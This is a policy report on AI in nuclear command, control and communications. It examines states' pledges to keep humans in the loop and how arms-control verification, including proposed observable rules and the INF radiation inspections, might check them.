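# Verifying and controlling military AI in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons: what international cooperation could require

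## How AI enters weapons of mass destruction, and how arms control is verified

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are nuclear, chemical and biological weapons; many definitions add radiological ones. States have tried to limit them mainly by treaty, but a treaty does little good if the parties cannot find out whether the others comply. The military organisations responsible for these weapons, above all the nuclear ones, now use artificial intelligence (AI), and several governments have promised that a human will always decide on nuclear use. As of December 2026, no agreement lets one state check whether another keeps this promise. Understanding what such a check would involve requires knowing how a nuclear order comes about and how arms control inspectors have worked since the Cold War.

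### From sensor to launch

Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, describes the use of a nuclear weapon as a long process in which the leader's decision comes near the end, though popular accounts reduce it to that decision. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, starts from the distinction in US doctrine between nuclear command and control, which is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which is the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people used to exercise that authority. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many ordinary military networks feed into them or could do so. A leader may have days to deliberate, but only minutes under launch on warning, which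 means firing back before the incoming missiles land.

The chain begins with early warning, in which infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine and radars then track the object. Both the United States and the Soviet Union automated some of this work during the Cold War to give officials more time to think about retaliation (Saltini, 2023, *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*). Those programs followed rules written by engineers. Machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from examples, could sort more data and discard more false tracks.

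*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that current US warning systems detect and track possible launches semi-automatically and leave the interpretation to human operators. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force to estimate whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, has announced plans for software that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence. Neither project shows that the operational warning system now uses a learned model.

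Someone then has to assess whether the track is an attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. Software could help officers make such judgments. Agahi mentions programs that compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and others that flag sensors that appear to be malfunctioning. Nobody has recordings of a large nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to rely heavily on synthetic training data. One of Saltini's concerns is how reliable such data is.

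A reported incident outside the nuclear chain of command illustrates how an AI error can spread through a military. *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, Ynet's detailed account of a September 2026 CNN report, describes how an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the cargo of a Chinese vessel in the Middle East. The chatbot misidentified the material, and the resulting assessment linked it to a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely and found the error. CNN relied on four anonymous sources and the Pentagon did not comment, so the details may change. The formatting step matters for nuclear warning because it made a chatbot's mistake look like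 a document that commanders normally trust.

If the attack seems real, staff present the leader with options, many of which planners prepared long before. A planning program could match forces to targets, simulate the adversary's reply and rank the results. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate decision-making", with humans keeping authority over decisions. Evidence on the other nuclear powers is weaker. Saltini tabulated what official sources and outside experts in five nuclear-weapon states had written about AI at each stage. British and French official documents mention planning support, and Chinese ones name command and decision-making as a priority for military AI. Much of this concerns military planning in general, so applying it to nuclear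 options is an inference. For Russia, her table lists no official sources at any stage, only experts, some of whom describe AI in day-to-day decision support and see a use for it in planning retaliation.

Public statements, including a joint one by China and the United States in November 2024, reserve the decision to use nuclear weapons for humans. Even in the Cold War, Saltini writes, planners generally considered automating this decision viable only if the human decision-makers were physically incapacitated. The Soviet Perimeter system was designed for that case, and by most accounts it still left the last step to a duty crew in a bunker. A machine that fires on its own is therefore the less likely danger. Shanahan worries more about a leader who decides freely but relies, perhaps unknowingly, on information that AI has shaped, and about automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a machine's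 output under stress and time pressure.

It is hard to say how strong that tendency would be in a nuclear crisis. The European Leadership Network, a security policy organisation, ran two tabletop exercises with experts from the five states for Saltini's study. Many participants preferred traditional systems to the AI ones. Leaders in the exercises tended to accept AI advice when it matched what they already believed, and younger participants trusted it more readily. These are workshop observations rather than results from a controlled experiment, but they suggest that the protection a human in the chain provides would vary.

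The order must then reach the crews. The US Navy's E-6B Mercury aircraft relays commands to ballistic-missile submarines and can launch land-based missiles from the air, according to IBTimes UK's *US Forces Rehearse Nuclear Crisis Response With E-6B 'Doomsday Planes'*, which covers an October 2026 exercise. AI could protect such links from intrusion or route messages around damaged ones. The defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity continues. Saltini considers a routing fault far less serious than a fault in decision software. But some of her Russian sources also raise the possibility of transmitting launch orders semi-automatically, which could remove a person who might have refused.

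AI changes human control least at the delivery stage. Long-range missiles have steered themselves for decades, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. Using AI to improve target recognition or evasion of defences would make the weapon more effective, which may unsettle an adversary, but it would not replace any decision that people still make at this stage.

Published accounts disagree about how far AI has already entered NC3, mostly because they differ on what counts as AI or as part of NC3. Saltini says the nuclear-weapon states integrated AI long ago, but she is referring to rule-based programs. In September 2025, Shanahan saw "no evidence" that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3, though he thought it almost certain to enter neighbouring systems. The cybersecurity work that Scharre and Depp mention is already closer to the core of NC3 than Shanahan's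 statement suggests. A treaty that banned "AI in NC3" without defining the term could put several parties in breach on the day they signed.

AI can also affect the chain from outside. If an adversary's software can find mobile launchers and submarines, their owner has reason to fear a disarming first strike and to fire sooner. The New York Times reviewed more than 100 Chinese studies on this subject in November 2026. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي*, the studies warned that American AI could cut the time for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less, and so push Beijing towards launch on warning. The 90-second figure describes a feared outcome that nobody has measured. Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, voiced the same fear about adversaries' AI in August 2026, saying in Eurasia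 Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* that it may compress decision timelines and raise the risk of escalation.

In chemical and biological weapons, AI matters mainly in research and production, where a model might help someone design a toxic agent or modify a pathogen. The main concern is what people can make, rather than how leaders receive warnings and send orders, so controls have to cover laboratories, factories and the models themselves.

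### How states check each other

In arms control, verification means gathering and analysing information to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, takes this definition from United Nations bodies and points out that computer scientists use the word to mean analysing whether software behaves as expected. Software can pass that test even when its owner uses it to violate a treaty.

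Arms control starts with a rule, followed by declarations, monitoring, inspections, a judgement on compliance and a response. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, included all of these steps. It allowed each side to deploy at most 1,550 strategic warheads and 700 missiles and bombers to carry them, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Twice a year each government declared what it had and where, and it notified the other of changes between declarations. Each side also monitored the other with its own satellites and other intelligence sensors, known as national technical means, and the treaty forbade interference with them. Inspectors could arrive at short notice up to 18 times a year, and on some visits they chose a missile and counted the warheads on it.

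With a declaration, inspectors need only check whether a particular base matches the list, rather than search the whole country and add up what they find. Even one unlisted missile is evidence of a breach.

The last two steps were political. Each government judged whether the other was complying, and a joint commission met to discuss disputes. In January 2023 the United States declared Russia non-compliant because Russia would not let inspections resume after a pause for the pandemic. Russia suspended its participation the following month, and the United States then withheld its own data. Verification had worked in the narrow sense that the breach was plain to everyone, but it could not make either side resume cooperation.

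### The Nitze standard

No inspection system finds every violation, so governments need a standard for how much detection is enough. The usual one comes from Paul Nitze, an American arms control negotiator and former deputy secretary of defense. He held that if the other side went beyond a treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States should be able to detect it early enough to respond and deny the violator the benefit.

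This standard requires less than certainty in two respects. First, it allows small violations to go undetected. Ten hidden warheads against a limit of 1,550 are about 0.6 per cent of the total allowed and would hardly change the outcome of a war, though several hundred might. Second, it allows detection to come late, provided it comes before the violator gains an advantage. Suppose, for illustration, that a single inspection has a one-in-five chance of exposing a secret missile programme. Five independent inspections would then have about a 67 per cent chance of exposing it, and ten about 89 per cent. If the programme needs years to produce a useful force, an unreliable inspection can meet the standard if it is repeated often enough, but the same inspection is close to useless if the violator needs only weeks.

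Mittelsteadt adds that a second purpose of verification is to discourage cheating. A government that cannot estimate its chance of being caught may decide not to cheat, even where inspectors would have missed it. Hiding a programme also takes money and effort. He concludes that the possibility of deception makes verification imperfect but not fruitless.

James Baker, as secretary of state, wanted a stricter threshold than Nitze's. Defending the first START treaty before the Senate in 1992, he said verification should also detect patterns of marginal violations, even ones that posed no immediate danger. This was reasonable, since small breaches can show what a government intends long before they add up to an advantage. Nitze's threshold also leaves open who decides what counts as militarily significant, though for missiles the two sides could at least argue about numbers.

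### What the main regimes check

The four main regimes differ in what they look at and in who does the looking.

| Regime | What it covers | How parties check | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Russian missile treaties, most recently New START | Numbers of strategic missiles, bombers and warheads | Data exchanges, satellites, short-notice inspections | Each government for itself |
| Safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Diversion of nuclear material from peaceful use, chiefly in states without nuclear weapons | Material accounts, seals, cameras, inspections, environmental samples | The agency's Board of Governors, which can report a state to the UN Security Council |
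| Chemical Weapons Convention | Destruction of stockpiles; misuse of the chemical industry | Declarations, routine inspections, challenge inspections on another party's request | The member states, through the treaty's own organisation |
| Biological Weapons Convention | A ban on developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons | No verification system; states exchange annual reports, and many send none | No standing body; a state can complain to the UN Security Council |

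None of these regimes covers how a state decides to fire. The missile treaties counted launchers and warheads but did not cover command systems. IAEA inspectors track uranium and plutonium, and they have no mandate to inspect the weapons programmes of the five recognised nuclear powers.

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international organisation would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. States would then have had much less to verify about one another. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI governance from across the nuclear field, including these early years, Cold War strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement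 American dominance, and that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The safeguards that followed applied mostly to other states.

### The end of New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) noted that the United States and Russia had no bilateral limit on strategic offensive arms for the first time in decades. They also described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two countries discussed a future agreement. Little seems to have come of it. In August, the Russian daily Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* reported that no dialogue was under way, and that Moscow had offered to keep the limits for the time being while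 Washington wanted a "better" agreement that included China. Moscow insists that future talks cannot ignore the British and French arsenals, according to VietNamNet.

The leaders of all three powers met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, declared that nuclear war must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. But The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) found no timetable in the text and no plan for arms control talks. Vladimir Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals.

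American and Russian inspectors stopped visiting each other's missile bases in March 2020, before the New START treaty expired, and never resumed. The people who know how to run these inspections have therefore been out of practice for more than six years. China has never accepted a treaty limit on the size of its nuclear arsenal, or inspections to check one. Any effort to verify the role of AI in nuclear command would have no working inspection arrangement among the three countries to build on.

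## What states have promised, and how a promise becomes a rule that can be checked

Without inspections, other governments can rely only on the nuclear powers' own statements about human control. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have since made similar statements. *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet from the Arms Control Association, an American research group, collects these statements and has no entry for Israel or North Korea. The group last reviewed it in July 2026. India restated its position in October 2026 (News India Times, 2026).

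### The pledges

| Date | Who | What humans would keep | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | United Kingdom | "human political control of our nuclear weapons", at all times | National strategy on AI in defence |
| August 2022 | United States, United Kingdom, France | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Joint working paper for the Review Conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) |
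| October 2022 | United States | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Nuclear Posture Review, a policy document |
| November 2024 | China, United States | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Accounts that each government released after Presidents Biden and Xi met |
| November 2025 | China | "ultimate responsibility", with all relevant weapons under human control | White paper on arms control |
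| February 2026 | India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Statement to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva |
| May 2026 | Russia | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgement in the nuclear field | National report to the NPT Review Conference |
| May 2026 | United States | A human "in the loop", in all cases, "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | National report to the NPT Review Conference |
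| October 2026 | India | "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" | Statement to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee |

Pakistan told the United Nations that it supports the principle and wants all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. None of these texts is a treaty, and each government can change its policy without asking the others.

The promises differ in what they cover. The joint paper of August 2022 covers whatever is critical to "informing" a decision, which includes early warning and the preparation of options. The Biden-Xi statement of 2024 covers only the decision itself. A state that let software write the attack assessment with nobody checking it would therefore break the 2022 pledge but not the 2024 one. Russia's "decisive role" wording applies to the whole nuclear field but is not tied to any particular action, so it is hard to say what would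 violate it.

The American wording has also changed. In 2022 it required a human for "all actions critical to" the president's decisions, and in 2026 "in all cases" for informing and executing them. The Arms Control Association treats the later text as a reaffirmation, and the drafters may have meant the same thing. But an inspector would need to know whether a human must be present at every critical action or just at some point in the process.

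The United States also tried to turn the formula into a shared norm. In 2023 the State Department launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a set of voluntary guidelines for other governments to endorse. Kimball (2026) reports in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that the original draft repeated the August 2022 formula almost word for word, but the version now published omits it. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, does not say why. A state that endorses the current declaration therefore promises nothing specific about nuclear use.

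The *Blueprint for Action*, the outcome of a 2024 summit in Seoul on responsible military AI, repeated the formula. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the document. By July 2026, however, Kimball was saying that the summit process lacked sufficient support from the United States, Russia and China, and covered too many subjects to deal with nuclear command properly.

### The vote of December 2025

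Mexico took the question to the UN General Assembly in autumn 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the Mexican draft on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23, by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

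The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they contain AI. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks them to tell relevant forums how they put those policies into practice, though voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". The resolution calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures but contains no procedure for checking whether states comply. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not legally bind even the states that vote for them.

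*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) sets out the reasons governments gave. Russia thought the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the matter among themselves before the Assembly took it up. France, Britain and the United States objected that the text ignored the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command, and China abstained on similar grounds. Pakistan objected partly because it found the resolution too narrow, since AI also creates nuclear risks outside the command system. It added that the drafters had overlooked how much states differ in how they manage these systems and what they disclose about them.

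These reasons concern who should define human control and how far it should reach, and none of them rejects human control itself. The resolution did ask for more than some governments had promised. China had accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, while Resolution 80/23 asks for it over the entire command system, including sensors and communications. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the four recognised nuclear powers that voted no wanted to stop even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct.

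At the same session, the US delegation gave a harsher explanation for its vote on a different resolution, warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). That resolution covered military AI more broadly and merely scheduled informal talks. The Assembly adopted it by 167 to 5, and the United States had supported a similar text a year earlier. The remark is not evidence of why Washington opposed 80/23, but it does suggest how the same delegation would respond to an international inspectorate for military AI.

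Resolution 80/23 put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026, and India's October statement came during that session's debate on nuclear weapons. Manish Tewari, the member of parliament who delivered it, said that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions". He said that humans "should" decide, which is slightly weaker than India's February statement that decisions "will" remain under human control. It is unclear whether the Assembly later adopted a successor to 80/23. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that the First Committee approved a Japanese disarmament text in late October, by 150 votes to 7, but does not give a result for the AI item.

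### Two conferences without the result that mattered

The five recognised nuclear powers and most other states belong to the NPT, and its members meet to review it about every five years. The 2026 Review Conference ended in May without an agreed text, the third in a row to do so. According to Kimball, the five had methodically forced out any passage committing them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. The United States and Russia had given their assurances about human control in national reports to that conference. Because no final document was agreed, these remained separate statements, each with its own wording.

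*UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, describes a declaration that the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons agreed on 4 December 2026. The declaration warned about AI in nuclear command and early-warning systems and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine of those states had boycotted the meeting.

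### What was agreed in Shenzhen

The summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 produced a declaration by three leaders and a separate understanding between two of them. The two are easy to confuse. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints the declaration in full. The declaration's four points concern UN reform, oil products, the International Criminal Court and nuclear war, and none of them mentions AI.

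The account of the understanding on AI comes from the American side. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC the next day that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. In a Reuters report of the interview, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes the scope in two ways. He says humans are to be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, but also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A nuclear strike would fall under either version, but Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi had affirmed two years earlier.

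In Xinhua's account of the same meeting, carried by Global Times (2026), Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account reports no agreement on military decisions. Bessent may still be right, since governments often publish only the parts of a conversation that suit them. But until there is a common text, we can say only that an American minister described an understanding in a television interview and that China's state news agency did not report it. The AI dialogue that the two governments had announced in September could produce such a text, but a dialogue does not by itself create a rule.

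### Three positions around the loop

Most of these pledges rely on the idea of a human "in the loop", a phrase that comes from debates about conventional weapons. Under the definition the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012, a human is in the loop when an operator must select specific targets and authorise an attack on them. A human "on the loop" supervises a system that acts without needing approval, and can stop it. When the human is "out of the loop", the system acts and nobody can intervene.

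In nuclear command, a president who picks from options ranked by software and gives the order is in the loop, while an officer who has five minutes to stop software from sending the order is on the loop. Most people would see an on-the-loop launch system as a clear breach of the promise that humans decide. Yet Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that each country has its own understanding of "human control" and that some may equate it with having a human either in or on the loop. A government that built an on-the-loop system could therefore claim to have kept its promise.

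Even if states agreed on what "in the loop" means, they would still have to decide which actions need a human. Su and colleagues found broad agreement that humans must take part in nuclear decisions, but no clear list from states of the actions that must stay under human oversight. States also define the systems differently. Su and colleagues write that in China, "nuclear command, control and communications" refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems, while the American definition also includes the infrastructure for warning, planning and managing forces. Two governments could therefore sign the same promise about "nuclear command systems" and mean different equipment.

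Russia has used this difficulty to argue against agreements. In comments to the United Nations in December 2024, it called human control an important constraint on weapons that use AI. But it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control", "traceability" and "explainability" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. That position is convenient for a state that prefers to regulate itself, but Russia is right about the drafting problem, since inspectors can't check compliance with a term that the parties read differently.

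Governments can agree on definitions when enough of them want to. Nearly 130 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) calls a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. For nuclear operations, however, the Arms Control Association finds that there are no agreed definitions and that the major nuclear-armed states are not actively discussing how to put the human-in-the-loop principle into practice or enforce it.

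### Approving without controlling

Suppose satellite data indicate that forty missiles are about thirty minutes from their targets. A program combines the satellite and radar data, labels the event an attack with 97 per cent confidence and ranks three responses. When the briefing reaches the national leader, six minutes remain to launch before the missiles land. Every adviser on the call is looking at the same summary. The leader is free to refuse, but nobody on the call can offer a reason to, and the leader approves the top-ranked option.

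A human selected the targets and authorised the attack, so was in the loop by the 2012 definition. But the human had no way to find out that the program might be wrong. In the false alarm of 1983, Stanislav Petrov did have reasons for doubt. The Soviet system showed only a handful of missiles, when a nuclear first strike would probably involve many more, and ground radars had not confirmed them. An officer who saw only a single verdict combining all the sensor data might never learn that the radars had not confirmed the attack.

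The confidence figure is misleading too. Suppose the system catches 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, the chance that an alarm is real is only about 1 per cent, because false alarms are about a hundred times as common as attacks. In a severe crisis, when the daily chance of attack might be one in a thousand, the chance that the same alarm is real rises to about 91 per cent. The difference comes entirely from the political situation, which people may understand better than a program trained on sensor data. They can only use that knowledge if they have time to think and can see the sensor readings themselves.

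Automation bias makes such approvals more likely. Mennesson and Harjani note that a model's recommendation can look more objective than a human assessment. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) also notes that operators who distrust the system may hesitate when they need to act quickly. Too much or too little trust can distort a decision even when the software works as intended. Humans were in the loop at every stage of the near-seizure of a Chinese ship in 2026, and most of them passed along a chatbot's error.

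If software does in one minute what used to take officers eight, a leader could have seven more minutes to decide. Su and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but militaries may instead use the saved time to act sooner. Karim (2026) reports in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* that Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament diplomat, told a forum in New York in November 2026 that fast AI processing could compress decision timelines and leave less room for deliberation and de-escalation. The outcome depends on the procedures commanders write for using the software, not on any technical feature of it.

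### A limit on risk instead of a phrase

Saltini and Pan conclude that a promise to keep humans in the loop gives a false sense of security. They propose that states instead agree to keep the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below a stated number, whatever mixture of people and machines each state uses. They model this on the regulation of civil nuclear power. American regulators at first prescribed safety equipment for reactors without calculating how likely each accident was. The regulators moved towards measurable goals after a 1975 study estimated those probabilities and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 showed the need for such work. In 1986 they set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. Operators have some freedom in how they meet such a goal, so the rule still applies when the technology changes.

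For nuclear command, Saltini and Pan suggest as an example a limit of one accidental launch in 10 million years. Analysts would test a command system against it with an event tree, a diagram that starts from one fault and follows each way in which later safeguards catch it or miss it. They describe a tree that begins when an AI system hallucinates threat data. They give no numbers for it, but invented ones show how the method works:

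- The AI produces a false threat of this kind once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year.
- Backup systems fail to correct it in 1 case out of 100.
- Operators who should check the original data fail to notice in 1 case out of 20.
- The leader orders a strike on the strength of the false report in 1 case out of 100.

Multiplying these gives 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0000005 accidental launches a year, or one every 2 million years. That is five times the limit, so the state would have to remove the AI system from this role or strengthen a safeguard. If automation bias led operators to miss half of the false threats instead of one in twenty, the risk would rise to one launch every 200,000 years. The best reason to calculate the risk, rather than rely on the phrase "human in the loop", is that the phrase describes both cases even though their risks differ by a factor of ten.

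This calculation has serious problems as a basis for checking another state. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one takes the earlier failures into account. If the backup system and the operators rely on the same model, one error can defeat both, and the true risk may be far higher than the product of their separate failure rates. Observation could not confirm the result directly either, because showing with 95 per cent confidence that accidents happen less than once in 10 million years would take about 30 million years of operation without one. The figure therefore rests on estimates for the components. The state being checked would supply these estimates, and it would be reluctant to give a rival the real failure rates of its warning system.

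Saltini and Pan concede that these techniques deal poorly with human and organisational behaviour, and that states may find they cannot quantify the risk with confidence. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile, because it would expose how little the human-control promise guarantees. That is persuasive advice for a government examining its own system. They also argue that fixed prescriptions would be exceedingly difficult to verify with something as intangible as AI, but a probability is no more tangible. A foreign inspector has a better chance of verifying rules about physical things, such as a cable, a switch or a building.

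### From one promise to four rules

A more practical approach would split the promise into smaller duties and tie each to something that a foreign official could see or measure. Kimball, for example, wants AI for early warning and launch systems to remain physically disconnected from launch authority, and he would bar AI-assisted software from selecting nuclear targets. The table splits "humans decide on nuclear use" into four rules. The set is illustrative, and no government has proposed it.

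| Rule | What an outsider could observe | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No output of AI or other automation can set off the transmission of a launch order | Whether cables or radio links join the warning and planning computers to the launch-order equipment at a declared site | Links at undeclared sites; software inside the launch-order equipment itself |
| Two people must act before an order takes effect, and either can stop it | Two sets of controls too far apart for one person to use; two people on duty; demonstrations and drills | An electronic bypass; whether the second person exercises any judgement |
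| A warning counts only if two independent kinds of sensor report the attack | Warning satellites and large radars, which rivals can already monitor; separate displays in the warning centre | Whether one program has processed both streams of data before anyone sees them |
| A minimum time must pass between the leader's briefing and the order | Physical steps that take time, such as fitting warheads stored away from their missiles; timings in a drill | The real timing in a crisis; secret instructions to skip the wait |

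The ban on machine-made orders has to cover more than AI. Mennesson and Harjani count only systems trained on large datasets as AI in this field. A treaty limited to their definition would permit a launcher that fired automatically on simple programmed conditions, such as a loss of contact with the capital after seismic sensors detected explosions. But a ban on all automation would be unworkable, since radios and encryption machines already relay orders without anyone touching each message. The rule would have to require an authorised person to initiate every order, but allow machines to relay it afterwards.

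The remaining case is AI used to route messages or protect the network from intrusion. It might delay or block an order, including an order to stop, though it would not start one. The American pledges cover decisions to end nuclear use as well as to begin it, so a fault that lost an order to stop could defeat their purpose. Negotiators could ban such software from these links, or allow it if states declare it. A ban would be simpler to check, but it would remove a defence against cyberattack that some militaries want.

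The difficulty with the two-person rule is deciding where in the chain to apply it. American missile crews already work in pairs, but the president alone can order nuclear use. Applying the rule to carrying out the order would therefore require very little change from the United States, while applying it to the decision would require the president to get someone else's consent. That would change who holds power over the arsenal and would have little to do with AI. Applying the rule only to carrying out orders would still have some value, because it would hinder the semi-automatic transmission of orders that some of Saltini's Russian sources thought possible. It would do less against automation bias, since two officers who trust the same screen don't provide independent checks.

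Independent sensors address that weakness more directly. Suppose that satellites and radars each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm on a given day and that their errors are unrelated. Both would be wrong on the same day only once in a million days. If both streams instead pass through one program that has a one-in-10,000 chance each day of falsely showing an attack in the combined picture, false alarms that appear to have double confirmation would be about a hundred times as frequent. The state would still own two kinds of sensor, and a satellite photograph would show no change. The rule therefore has to require separate processing until a person compares the results. To comply, states that have only one kind of warning sensor would have to build another or promise not to launch on warning at all.

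A minimum time for review would require the largest concession from states, because it constrains nuclear strategy. If an intercontinental missile flies for 30 minutes, detection and assessment take five, and sending the order and launching take another five, 20 minutes are left, which is enough for a ten-minute minimum. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast might arrive in 12 minutes. The same steps would leave only two minutes for review, so the minimum would rule out launching before impact. A state that relies on launch on warning would see the rule as a demand to absorb a nuclear strike before retaliating. Supporters such as Kimball, who already wants nuclear-armed states to move away from prompt retaliation, would welcome that effect.

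Whether anyone can check a delay depends on its form. A software timer is weak evidence because its owner can change the setting. A warhead stored in a separate building takes time to fit, and moving it may be visible. Since 1998 India has sponsored a General Assembly resolution on reducing nuclear danger, and it advocates taking weapons off high alert to prevent accidental escalation. Diplomats designed such measures long before AI became a concern, but they would slow down a leader acting on mistaken advice whether it came from a general or a machine.

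The leader in the earlier example, who approved a strike in six minutes based on one merged report, would have complied with the ban on machine-made orders. Two officers could then have carried out the order as required. Only the rules on independent sensors and review time would have interfered. Their most important parts, the processing of data and the timing of a real decision, are also the hardest for outsiders to see. If governments adopted only the rules that are easiest to check, they would guard mainly against a machine that fires by itself and do little to change how a human approves a strike.

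Saltini and Pan's objection to prescriptions applies to these four as well, since a state could obey them all and still run an unacceptable risk. But the two approaches can support each other. A government can use event trees with secret figures about its own system to find out which safeguards matter most, then offer rivals a rule about those safeguards that does not require it to reveal the figures. For any of this to work, the parties would first have to list the warning centres, command posts and links the rules cover. No nuclear-armed state has published such a list for others to check.

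## Why software is harder to verify than a missile

Inspectors who reach a declared command post still need something to measure, which missile inspectors usually had. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20. It did not cover the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with a range of 10,500 kilometres, which the Soviet Union planned to station at some of its old SS-20 bases. The SS-25 travelled in a sealed canister on a mobile launcher, and American negotiators worried that some of those canisters might contain SS-20s.

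### One warhead or three

The Soviet SS-20 missile carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Warheads give off fast neutrons, which pass through the wall of a missile canister, so a detector outside can pick up the difference. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, an American team measured the neutrons coming from canisters at a Soviet SS-20 base and a Soviet SS-25 base in the summer of 1989. The Soviet escorts confirmed the readings on the spot, and the two governments used them as a benchmark from then on.

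Under rules agreed that December, inspectors at a converted base measured the outside of each canister and compared the result with the benchmark. If the two differed by no more than 50 per cent, the missile counted as permitted. Otherwise, the Soviet side had to open the canister for inspection. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have the Soviet side open it.

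This worked partly because the signal was stable. Nobody can switch off the neutrons from a warhead, and they stay much the same from one inspection to the next. The Soviet Union could have tried to absorb them with shielding, but the inspectors might have chosen to open the shielded canister. It could also have removed two warheads from an SS-20, but the missile would then have been much less useful.

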